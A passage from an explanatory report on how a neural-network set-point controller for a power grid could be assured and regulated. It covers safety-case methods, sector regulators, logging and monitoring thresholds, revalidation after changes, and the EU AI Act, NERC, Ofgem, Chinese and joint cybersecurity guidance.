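In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument's content. A test and a proof that support the same claim in different ways should raise confidence in it, yet both formulas count the second piece of support as another possible source of error. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims are related, and only after checking the logic and looking for defeaters. They also warn against relying too much on numbers. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

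### What nuclear, aviation and rail regulators accept

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals instead of prescribing methods, so a plant owner may propose AI if its safety case shows that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes discussions with plant owners about two concepts that use machine learning to interpret images. The partners included Sellafield and the company building Hinkley Point C. ONR found no fundamental reason why the concepts would be incompatible with existing rules, but it says this is not a formal position and a separate team would assess any real application. It also reports only limited operational use of AI in nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Owners may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until they understand the risks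 better.

According to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. Their company builds systems in which validated physics overrides learned components, so they have an interest in this interpretation. The set-point system would fit that expectation fairly well, because every proposal must pass a power-flow check. International work is still at the rehearsal stage. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. We found no approval of AI for a safety-significant nuclear role.

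Aviation is closest to having a dedicated standard. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues still described the standard as in development. Guidance for controllers trained by reinforcement learning will probably take longer, since EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for them, due in June 2027.

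The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what it calls learning assurance. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, this guidance and its American equivalent place the learned component under an independently designed monitor with hard limits and under human supervision. We found no certification of an aircraft system with a learned component in a safety-critical role. The nearest example is an airspace management system with AI that the US Federal Aviation Administration put into service in September 2026, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

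Railways are the most cautious. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, say that the industry currently uses AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance. A draft amendment to the European rail software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on AI but no new requirements. It lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently be expected to solve:

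- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- validating that the software has learned the right function
- coping with adversarial inputs and with models that learn correlations instead of causes

The second and third problems are easier for the set-point network than for most systems, because engineers can prove some of its limits and compare its answers with a solver's. A camera system that looks for people on the track has no formula to check its answers against. We found no approval of a learned component for a safety-critical rail function either, although approvals of individual products can get little publicity in any of these industries.

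### Logs, thresholds and incident reports

The side claim that the evidence describes the present system needs continuous support. For each run, the utility should record the measurements and their times, the versions of the network and grid model, the switch record and line ratings, the proposal, the monitor's result, what the operator did and the flows that followed. The network's 198 inputs and 108 outputs take about 260 MB a year. Storing every line flow from all 240 N-1 cases would add only about 38 GB, so the utility can afford to keep them.

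Engineers can test the log by picking an old decision at random and rerunning it. If the rerun doesn't produce the same proposal and the same verdict from the monitor, the log is missing something.

The utility should also set thresholds in advance for when to investigate. Suppose the monitor's expected rejection rate in the safety case is 1% of proposals, or about three a day. If rejections were independent, nine or more in a day would occur by chance about once a year, so nine is a reasonable trigger. In practice, rejections will cluster on afternoons when the grid is under stress, so this trigger will cause some false alarms. The utility should also investigate if there are too few rejections. Three days in a row with none would occur by chance about once in 16 years, and might mean that the monitor has stopped working.

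Some events, such as an approved proposal overloading a line, should trigger the neural network's immediate suspension. The incident report should identify which claim in the safety case the event contradicts, so engineers know which part to repair. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for autonomous robots, would make every confirmed failure a compulsory test for the next version. This is sensible, but testers should keep some variations of each failure hidden from developers, who may otherwise train the network to handle only the recorded case.

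### What to repeat after a change

| Change | What to repeat | What normally remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the network | Data checks, proofs, replay, simulation and shadow operation | Tests of the monitor's calculations, the solver and the relays |
| A supplier updates a language model | Every acceptance test of the model with its harness, instructions and tools | Tests of separate checkers that the update did not touch |
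| The utility builds a new power line | The grid model, operating conditions, training data, retraining and its tests, monitor, solver, relay settings and operator training | Tests of control computers and communication links |
| An engineer corrects a line rating | Monitor and solver settings, a replay of past decisions, and any proof about that line's flow | Proofs about generator voltage targets |

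Retraining affects so much because it changes the model's weights. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that even fine-tuning a validated model makes the earlier proofs and validation obsolete. If retraining also extends the range of permitted loads, the utility has to revise the operating conditions, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe as slow and costly.

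The amount of testing limits how often developers can retrain. A network retrained every three months would never finish the 104-day shadow trial behind the one-in-10,000 claim. The utility can retrain less often, rely more on simulation, or write a safety case that depends mainly on the monitor and fallback. It can also agree in advance with the regulator which changes are routine. Eide and Holt cite the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans for medical devices as a model. A similar plan for the network might permit retraining on newer data if the design and operating conditions stay the same and the new version passes every test.

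To deal with suppliers' updates, the draft rail amendment advises developers who use cloud-based tools to record the versions of the models, data and outside services those tools use. It also advises them to consider keeping local copies in case the supplier withdraws the tool.

A new power line is the largest change in the table, even though the AI is unchanged. It changes how power divides across the grid and raises the number of single losses from 240 to 241. If nobody updated the monitor's grid model, the monitor would approve unsafe set-points. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes this kind of failure as another defeater, in which a monitor goes out of date as its surroundings change.

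### Continuously updated safety cases

Several researchers want software to keep the safety case current. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work that connects the tools for training and releasing models with certification, so that monitoring can trigger new evidence and another evaluation. Eide and Holt go further and define compliance as a distance

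Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where S(t) is the present state of the system and B is the range of states that the assessor certified. If Δ exceeds an agreed margin, the system loses some of its authority or has to be evaluated again. They concede that nobody can measure Δ directly, so in practice engineers would track a set of indirect measures. The scheme is a proposal, without a trial behind it.

If the system's surroundings slowly drift from those at certification, Eide and Holt would require recertification instead of restricting the system. A utility should both restrict the system and have it recertified, because it has a solver that can run the grid during the assessment.

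Software can update the number of failure-free runs every five minutes and find claims whose evidence has expired. Deciding whether a new type of failure undermines the safety argument is harder to automate. If the monitor were using an outdated switch record, for example, the number of approved proposals would keep rising and look better each day.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who write a safety case want the system to be approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept this concern as valid. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* repeats the warning that a case whose authors do not challenge their assumptions is just a "paper exercise". Chen and colleagues add that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already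 made.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A utility could make the same mistake by assuming that a network is safe because it has run for three years of mild weather.

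Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. An explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a pile of test reports does not. Assurance 2.0 is designed to make such challenges routine, through defeaters and countercases, rather than leave them to outside reviewers near the end.

There is little evidence so far that this works better in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers, but that is not a controlled comparison. Few practitioners seem to use the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study in which at most two of 19 named it as a way of gaining confidence. Recording defeaters can also become paperwork. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts how many of the listed doubts engineers have resolved.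 A team could score 19 out of 20 by listing and resolving 19 trivial doubts while the doubt about the switch record remains unresolved.

A regulator can check more directly how carefully a safety case was prepared by choosing a few claims, asking for the raw logs behind them, and paying an independent team to write the case against it. That team should have access to the model and the grid data, because the shared causes of failure that invalidate a safety case are rarely visible in the document.

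## Meeting the law, grid reliability rules and regulators' guidance

The law may not require a utility to write a safety case for the set-point network. Some laws, above all the EU's AI Act, regulate AI systems themselves. Grid reliability rules specify what the grid must withstand, whatever software the operator uses. Governments have also published a good deal of non-binding advice about AI in control systems.

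### When the EU AI Act covers a grid

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the qualifying uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas, heating or water supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed interpretation so far and sets two conditions that a system has to meet.

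The system must perform a safety function by directly protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure against harm to people or property. The Commission lists six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting maintenance needs that would be dangerous to ignore, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise and tools used solely for cybersecurity do not count.

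The operator must also be a critical entity, meaning that its national government has designated it under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Utilities do not have to tell suppliers whether they have this status, but they can require compliance with the Act in a purchase contract.

The Commission gives these examples for the four kinds of supply:

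| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns; guarding a site with cameras, radar or drone control | Forecasting demand or imbalances; warning the control centre of a likely outage; checking photographs of installed meters |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
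| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant and can only detect problems |
| Water | A pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |

The two electricity columns are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes a tool that detects anomalies and helps operators make decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not one that detects anomalies and warns operators of an outage so that they can switch load. Its reason is that the second tool is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. But the first tool does not act by itself either, and the Commission states elsewhere in the draft that adding a human decision-maker does not change a system's class.

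The difference may be how much else protects the grid. The Commission tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and it excludes the pipeline tool partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. This is reasonable if the backup is independent, but the passage on backups includes no test for that. A utility could count its monitor, solver and operators as three backups, even though one wrong switch record can cause all three to fail.

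The European Commission acknowledges in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and the final version is due by the end of 2026.

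A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects this exemption to be of little use to infrastructure operators, because directly protecting a grid goes beyond such tasks.

### What high-risk status requires

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that builds its own set-point network for its own control room is both. If the network were high-risk, the main duties would be:

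| Duty | What it would mean for the set-point network |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Keep the hazard analysis up to date as the grid changes |
| Use relevant and representative data | Include enough hot afternoons and unusual grid layouts |
| Document the design and tests | Record how the developers trained and verified each version |
| Log events automatically | Keep the inputs, proposals and rejections for at least six months |
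| Give users clear instructions | State the operating conditions and the known ways of failing |
| Allow human oversight | Let trained staff override or stop the network |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the network's accuracy and protect it against bad data and attacks |

A utility with a good safety case would already have most of this material. The duties are less demanding than they look in one respect, because the Act sets no maximum failure rate. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and lets the provider work out what that is. A provider could meet every duty in the table with a network that makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 runs, or once in a million, as long as it could justify that rate.

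For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes into use. National market surveillance authorities can then demand the documents, order corrections or take the system off the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

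### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, came out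 in October 2026. The others, including those that will set out how robust a product has to be, are still in development.

McCann FitzGerald point out that the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives utilities an incentive to avoid the Act's duties by putting systems into service before the 2027 date and then leaving their design alone, even if a redesign would make them safer. It is debatable whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change, but adding a wind farm's output as a new input probably would.

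### Whether the Act covers the set-point network

The case against coverage is that the network's purpose is to find cheap set-points. The Commission excludes tools that optimise cost or efficiency without directly protecting the infrastructure, and here the relays protect the equipment, the monitor checks each proposal, and the solver can take over. The Commission even excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm. A recital in the Act also describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, whereas set-points are part of the grid's normal functioning.

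One argument for coverage is that the set-point network's output moves 54 generators. In the Commission's road-traffic examples, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but a tool that analyses traffic flow is not, partly because it does not directly trigger any change. The set-point network is much more like the traffic-light system. The Act's original definition of a safety component covers both components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A network that overloads a line fits the second category well, although the Commission's draft concentrates on the first.

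The Digital Omnibus narrows the concept further. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, a European transport-technology group, interprets the change as excluding systems used solely for convenience, general assistance or performance optimisation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the change is in a new Article 6(1a) that applies from August 2028. Article 6(1) deals with regulated products, while grids come under Annex III through Article 6(2), so the narrower definition may not apply to them.

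The set-point network described here is probably not high-risk, because the Commission explicitly excludes optimisation and the network has conventional protection around it. This conclusion depends on that protection staying conventional. If the developers replaced the monitor with a learned one, the new monitor would directly prevent harm and so would be high-risk. The network might then be high-risk too, because the Commission treats several AI components with a combined purpose as one system.

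The result is hard to defend as a ranking of risk. All the duties in the table would apply to a learned detector that only raises an alarm about grid stability, but none would apply to a learned controller that changes every generator's output. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the network is at usage level C and needs assurance for its indirect effect, which the Commission sets aside. A court could disagree with the Commission, so the utility should record its reasons for treating the network as outside the Act and review them after every design change.

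EU grid rules apply whether a neural network or a person chooses the set-points. For example, a 2017 regulation on system operation requires transmission operators to follow the N-1 rule.

### Reliability standards in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but transmission operators have to follow NERC's reliability standards, which became mandatory in 2007, after the 2003 blackout. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards. NERC and its regional organisations audit the companies that use, own or operate the bulk grid, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

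Most of these standards set results that operators must achieve or tasks they must perform. Operators must keep supply and demand balanced within set limits and assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, both as it is and as it would be after possible failures. They also need certified staff in the control room, and a neural network cannot be certified. Separate security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), cover access to control systems, software changes and supplier risks. CIP duties are heaviest for control systems that NERC grades as high-impact and lightest for low-impact ones.

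We know of no NERC standard with requirements specific to AI, but several apply to it indirectly. One requires operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their half-hourly assessments. It also requires a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software fails, a protection FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. If a utility used a neural network for its contingency studies, an auditor could ask how staff would know if the results were bad.

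The auditor would have fewer rules to apply if a dangerous proposal did no damage. Suppose the set-point network proposes a setting that would overload a line, the monitor misses it, and demand falls before the line heats up. The operator may have broken a limit for a few minutes, but no standard covers the network's failure rate, its training data or the share of bad proposals that the monitor misses. The software-change rules were also written before this problem arose. They require a utility to track the versions of the software on its important control systems, but a utility and its auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a new file of weights is a new version.

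NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. It may shape good practice, but it creates no duties, so an auditor cannot penalise a utility for departing from it. Federal guidance is voluntary too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has a general framework for managing AI risks, and the Department of Homeland Security published one in November 2024 suggesting how cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners should divide responsibility.

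States regulate the local distribution networks that NERC's standards mostly don't cover. New York has gone furthest towards finding out how its utilities use AI. Its Public Service Commission ordered the inventory described in the opening section partly because it did not know how widespread that use was. The order requires utilities to disclose their uses of AI but does not itself limit those uses. Disclosure is still a necessary first step, because a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can audit it.

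### Ofgem's guidance and its AI Reg Lab

Britain has no general AI law either, but electricity companies have binding duties under their licences, under safety law and, if they are large enough, under regulations on network security. The energy regulator, Ofgem, enforces the licences, and the Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to people. If a transmission company broke the grid's security standard because of a bad neural network, it would be just as responsible as if an engineer had made the mistake.

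Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* is good-practice guidance that the regulator encourages companies to adopt. It covers governance, risk assessment and staff competence, with examples from the sector. Most of Ofgem's changes in May 2026 concern explanation. The guidance now includes a practice on keeping explainability and transparency proportionate to risk, a section on explainable AI in grid management, and clearer text on black boxes. Under the guidance, companies that use AI for forecasting should explain the method and the factors that influence a prediction.

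A utility that followed the new text carefully would still need the monitor for its set-point network, because explaining one proposal does not limit what the network proposes next.

Ofgem also runs sessions in which a company tests a real or hypothetical use of AI against the guidance and the wider rules, with a panel of independent experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports on the session of 25 February 2026. An energy company and its partner brought a pilot in which generative AI sorts old equipment records, fills gaps in them, partly with synthetic data, and builds a structured model of the company's assets. The company hopes to use the results for predictive maintenance and a digital twin.

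The participants were most specific about the invented data, for which they wanted strict validation criteria and a clear mark separating authoritative records from the AI's inferences. They warned that this data could introduce safety-critical errors or give engineers misplaced confidence. They also wanted a full audit trail of what the AI changed and why, operators with the skill and authority to challenge it, and consistent checks on outside suppliers, including where those suppliers store the data.

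This pilot moves no equipment, but its errors could reach equipment through other software. For example, the AI might fill in a missing line rating with a value that is 5% too high, and a year later the set-point monitor might treat that value as measured. In Rafy's experiment, raising every rating by 5% made a monitor accept one in ten unsafe actions. Marking each inferred entry would let the monitor use a lower, more cautious rating for that line.

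The findings are the participants' opinions about one pilot. Ofgem stresses that they are not its own position or an approval, but it is considering them as it reviews its approach.

### China's targets for AI in energy

The Chinese government has put more effort into speeding up adoption. In September 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued a joint policy on "AI plus energy". By 2027 they want at least five specialised large models in deep use across grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, along with ten or more demonstration projects and a hundred typical applications.

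The policy is not a law with penalties, but state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid and have strong reasons to meet a government target. The most binding requirements come from cybersecurity rules for power control systems, in force since January 2025, which require operators to divide their computers into security zones and isolate the ones that control equipment. Isolation protects a learned controller from attackers but does not prevent the controller's own errors. Companies also get no credit for rejecting a bad controller, because the target counts deployments.

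### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most practical official advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia published guidance on AI in operational technology with other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is not binding in any of these countries. The agencies organise it around four principles.

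The first is to understand AI, including the ways it can fail and the skills that staff may lose by depending on it. Staff should learn to check an AI's output against another source, such as a separate voltage reading. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The second principle is to consider whether the job needs AI at all. An operator should look first at established tools, which for a grid as small as the 118-bus example would mean keeping the solver. If AI is still the better choice, the operator should find out what the supplier has built in. The agencies recommend asking for:

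- a list of the software components in the product, and where its AI models run
- notice if the supplier discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action
- limits on the supplier's use of operating data for training
- the ability to run on site, without a constant internet connection
- control over when to disable the AI features

The third principle is to set up governance and assurance. Senior managers, control engineers and security staff should share defined responsibilities, and testing should progress from simple simulations to real hardware before the system goes live. Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The agencies concede that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

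Under the fourth principle, operators build oversight and failsafes into the system. They keep an inventory of AI components, log inputs and outputs, and make sure a process can return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies would limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They also warn that a problem can grow before an operator notices it, so they suggest safety thresholds that bring a person in at the right moment. Such thresholds suit the set-point network better than having an operator approve all 288 proposals a day, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

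The agencies also ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a tool checks 2,000 transformers a week, one of which is about to fail, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, staff get about 20 false alarms for each real fault. After a few months they may stop checking the alarms.

The guidance is weaker on how accurate an AI system must be. In its worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets numerical targets for downtime (25% lower), maintenance costs (15% lower) and equipment effectiveness (10% higher), and caps network bandwidth. But it requires only that false alarms be rare, and it sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss.

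The guidance on architecture is more concrete. Where possible, data should flow out of the control network to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. A forecasting tool can work this way, but a controller has to send set-points back to the generators, so the return path needs its own checks.

### Suppliers, incidents, small utilities and the power to stop

The same four problems come up in each jurisdiction, and the binding rules deal with them quite differently:

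| Problem | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's responsibility | Direct duties on providers of high-risk AI | The utility manages supplier risk; suppliers have no duties under NERC's standards | Mostly a matter of contract |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents with high-risk AI; major disruptions at critical entities | Listed grid events and cyber incidents | Large interruptions and network-security incidents |
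| Small utilities | Outside the high-risk duties unless designated as critical | Often outside NERC's standards or subject to lighter ones | Licence and safety duties apply; network-security rules cover larger operators |
| Power to stop the AI | Staff must be able to stop a high-risk system, and authorities can withdraw it | Operators must act to keep the grid reliable, with no rule about AI | Regulators can enforce licence and safety duties, with no rule about AI |

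The AI Act is the only one of these regimes that puts duties on the company that built the model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, confirms that the Act also applies to providers based outside the EU. But if the set-point network is not high-risk, its supplier has none of the high-risk duties, and a European utility, much like an American one, has to get what it needs through the contract.

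Suppliers also have reason to take care because they may be liable after an accident. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive protects individuals, so a utility whose transformer burned would still have to rely on its contract. The Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In the United States, many utilities' tariffs limit what customers can recover after an outage, so regulators' penalties are the main financial pressure on the utility.

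Most incident-reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. The AI Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate law requires critical entities to notify authorities of significant disruptions, normally within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission has drafted guidance to reduce duplicate reports when one event falls under both laws. In the United States, a utility the size of the running example has to report an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of demand lasting 15 minutes. None of these rules would require anyone to report a dangerous proposal that the monitor caught, or one that it missed but that caused no harm.

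Near misses matter because each utility sees so few failures. Suppose 40 utilities use the same supplier's model, and it makes one dangerous error at each of them every ten years on average. Each utility has about a 90% chance of seeing no error in a given year, but together they would see about four, enough for somebody to recognise a pattern. The joint guidance says suppliers should tell customers when they discover that their AI can give improper advice, but a supplier cannot do so unless its customers report what they see.

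Small utilities have the least protection. A municipal company with 20,000 customers may be outside the AI Act's high-risk category and most of NERC's standards, and it has little power to demand a component list from a large supplier. A bad tool at one such company does limited harm, but if hundreds of them use the same tool and it makes the same mistake in the same heatwave, it could do as much damage as a failure at a large operator. Rules that decide coverage by the size of each utility don't account for this shared risk. Small utilities could buy jointly, with one set of acceptance tests and one contract.

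Staff at most utilities presumably already have the authority to stop the AI, because somebody in the control room is responsible for the grid, but they may not be able to use it in practice. The joint guidance recommends that the customer rather than the supplier control the off switch, and that the process be able to continue without AI. The right to stop the set-point network is of little use if the solver's licence has expired or nobody has run it for a year. The utility should therefore practise switching to the solver regularly and record who can order the switch at any hour.

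### Binding AI rules or outcome-based rules

People who favour outcome-based rules argue that a power cut affects customers the same way whatever kind of software caused it. The N-1 rule applies equally to a neural network, a conventional solver and a human dispatcher. It needs no definition of AI or of a safety component, so it avoids the kind of puzzle that the Commission's examples create. A regulator can also check a line's flow against its limit more easily than it can judge whether training data were representative. If extra paperwork keeps utilities on older tools, the public is still exposed to those tools' failures.

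Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act over-regulates high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus provided more time but made changes that were "more cosmetic than real". The slow progress on standards supports part of this complaint, since a provider that wanted to comply early would have waited three years for documents explaining how to do so.

The argument for binding AI rules is that outcomes reveal unsafe systems too late. Grid failures are rare, so a learned component can be unsafe for years before severe weather exposes the problem. An operator whose network failed in half of all heavily stressed intervals, as in the earlier testing example, could pass every reliability audit until the first bad summer. For the same reason, nuclear and aviation regulators want evidence before a system goes into service.

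Outcome rules also put the whole burden on the operator. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make this point about machinery, which the Digital Omnibus removed from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. They imagine a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They want responsibility to rest with the companies that design, make and deploy such systems, and argue that technical standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. A dispatcher who approved a plausible but wrong set-point would be in the same position as the driver.

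For grids, outcome-based rules are probably enough for tools whose mistakes show up quickly and do little damage. An error in a demand forecast, for example, is visible within a day, and the utility bears the cost. Such rules are not enough for a component like the set-point network, whose worst errors are rare and potentially very damaging. But the AI Act, as the Commission now reads it, would probably not cover that network, so adopting the same law elsewhere would not fill the gap.

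A better rule could be short and fit within the existing reliability standards. Before letting software that nobody can review line by line change set-points, the operator would have to show an auditor the software's operating conditions, evidence for its failure rate under stress, a tested fallback and a log. The operator would also have to report near misses to a body that sees every utility's reports. The rule would apply to a learned controller whether or not anyone called it a safety component, and auditors who already visit control rooms could check compliance. The main objection is that those auditors know power systems far better than neural networks, so regulators would have to hire or train people who can tell good evidence from bad.
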